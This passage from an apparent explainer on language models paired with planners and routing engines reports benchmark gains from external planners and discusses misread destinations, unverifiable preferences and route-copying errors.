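How much a planner helps now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) had models write a formal description of each problem, which a planner then solved. With the planner, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four sets and over 90% in the fourth, much better than it did alone. GPT-5-mini improved from 76.6% to 91.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the planner.

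The dispute has few practical consequences for ordinary routes, because conventional solvers exist for them, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept that such solvers can be orders of magnitude more efficient. Their loop is more useful for requests that are hard to state formally, such as a holiday with a budget and a variety of attractions. In a test of such plans, the best earlier methods got 0.7% right with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding outside checks raised that about sixfold, but the great majority of plans still failed.

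### Errors that a correct engine does not prevent

If the model picks the wrong branch of a shop, or a different town with the same name, the routing engine will still return a valid route, but to the wrong place. Yuan and colleagues let users correct the model's interpretation of a request in conversation, which works only if users notice the mistake. Showing users the address and the interpreted preferences before the search would make mistakes easier to notice.

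Preferences are harder to verify because the route may be sensible even when the model has misread them. Someone who wanted a scenic walk and gets the fastest one may never find out. The engine also can't apply a limit that its data leave out, such as the difficulty of the traverse in the Tatras.

The model can also alter a correct route while passing it on, for example by dropping a station from a long list. No study has measured these copying errors separately. The closest evidence is that general models gave a few disconnected routes even when they had Amap's transit suggestions, and copying errors may explain only some of those. A developer can prevent copying errors by having the model return only the number of the suggestion it chose and having the program display the engine's route.
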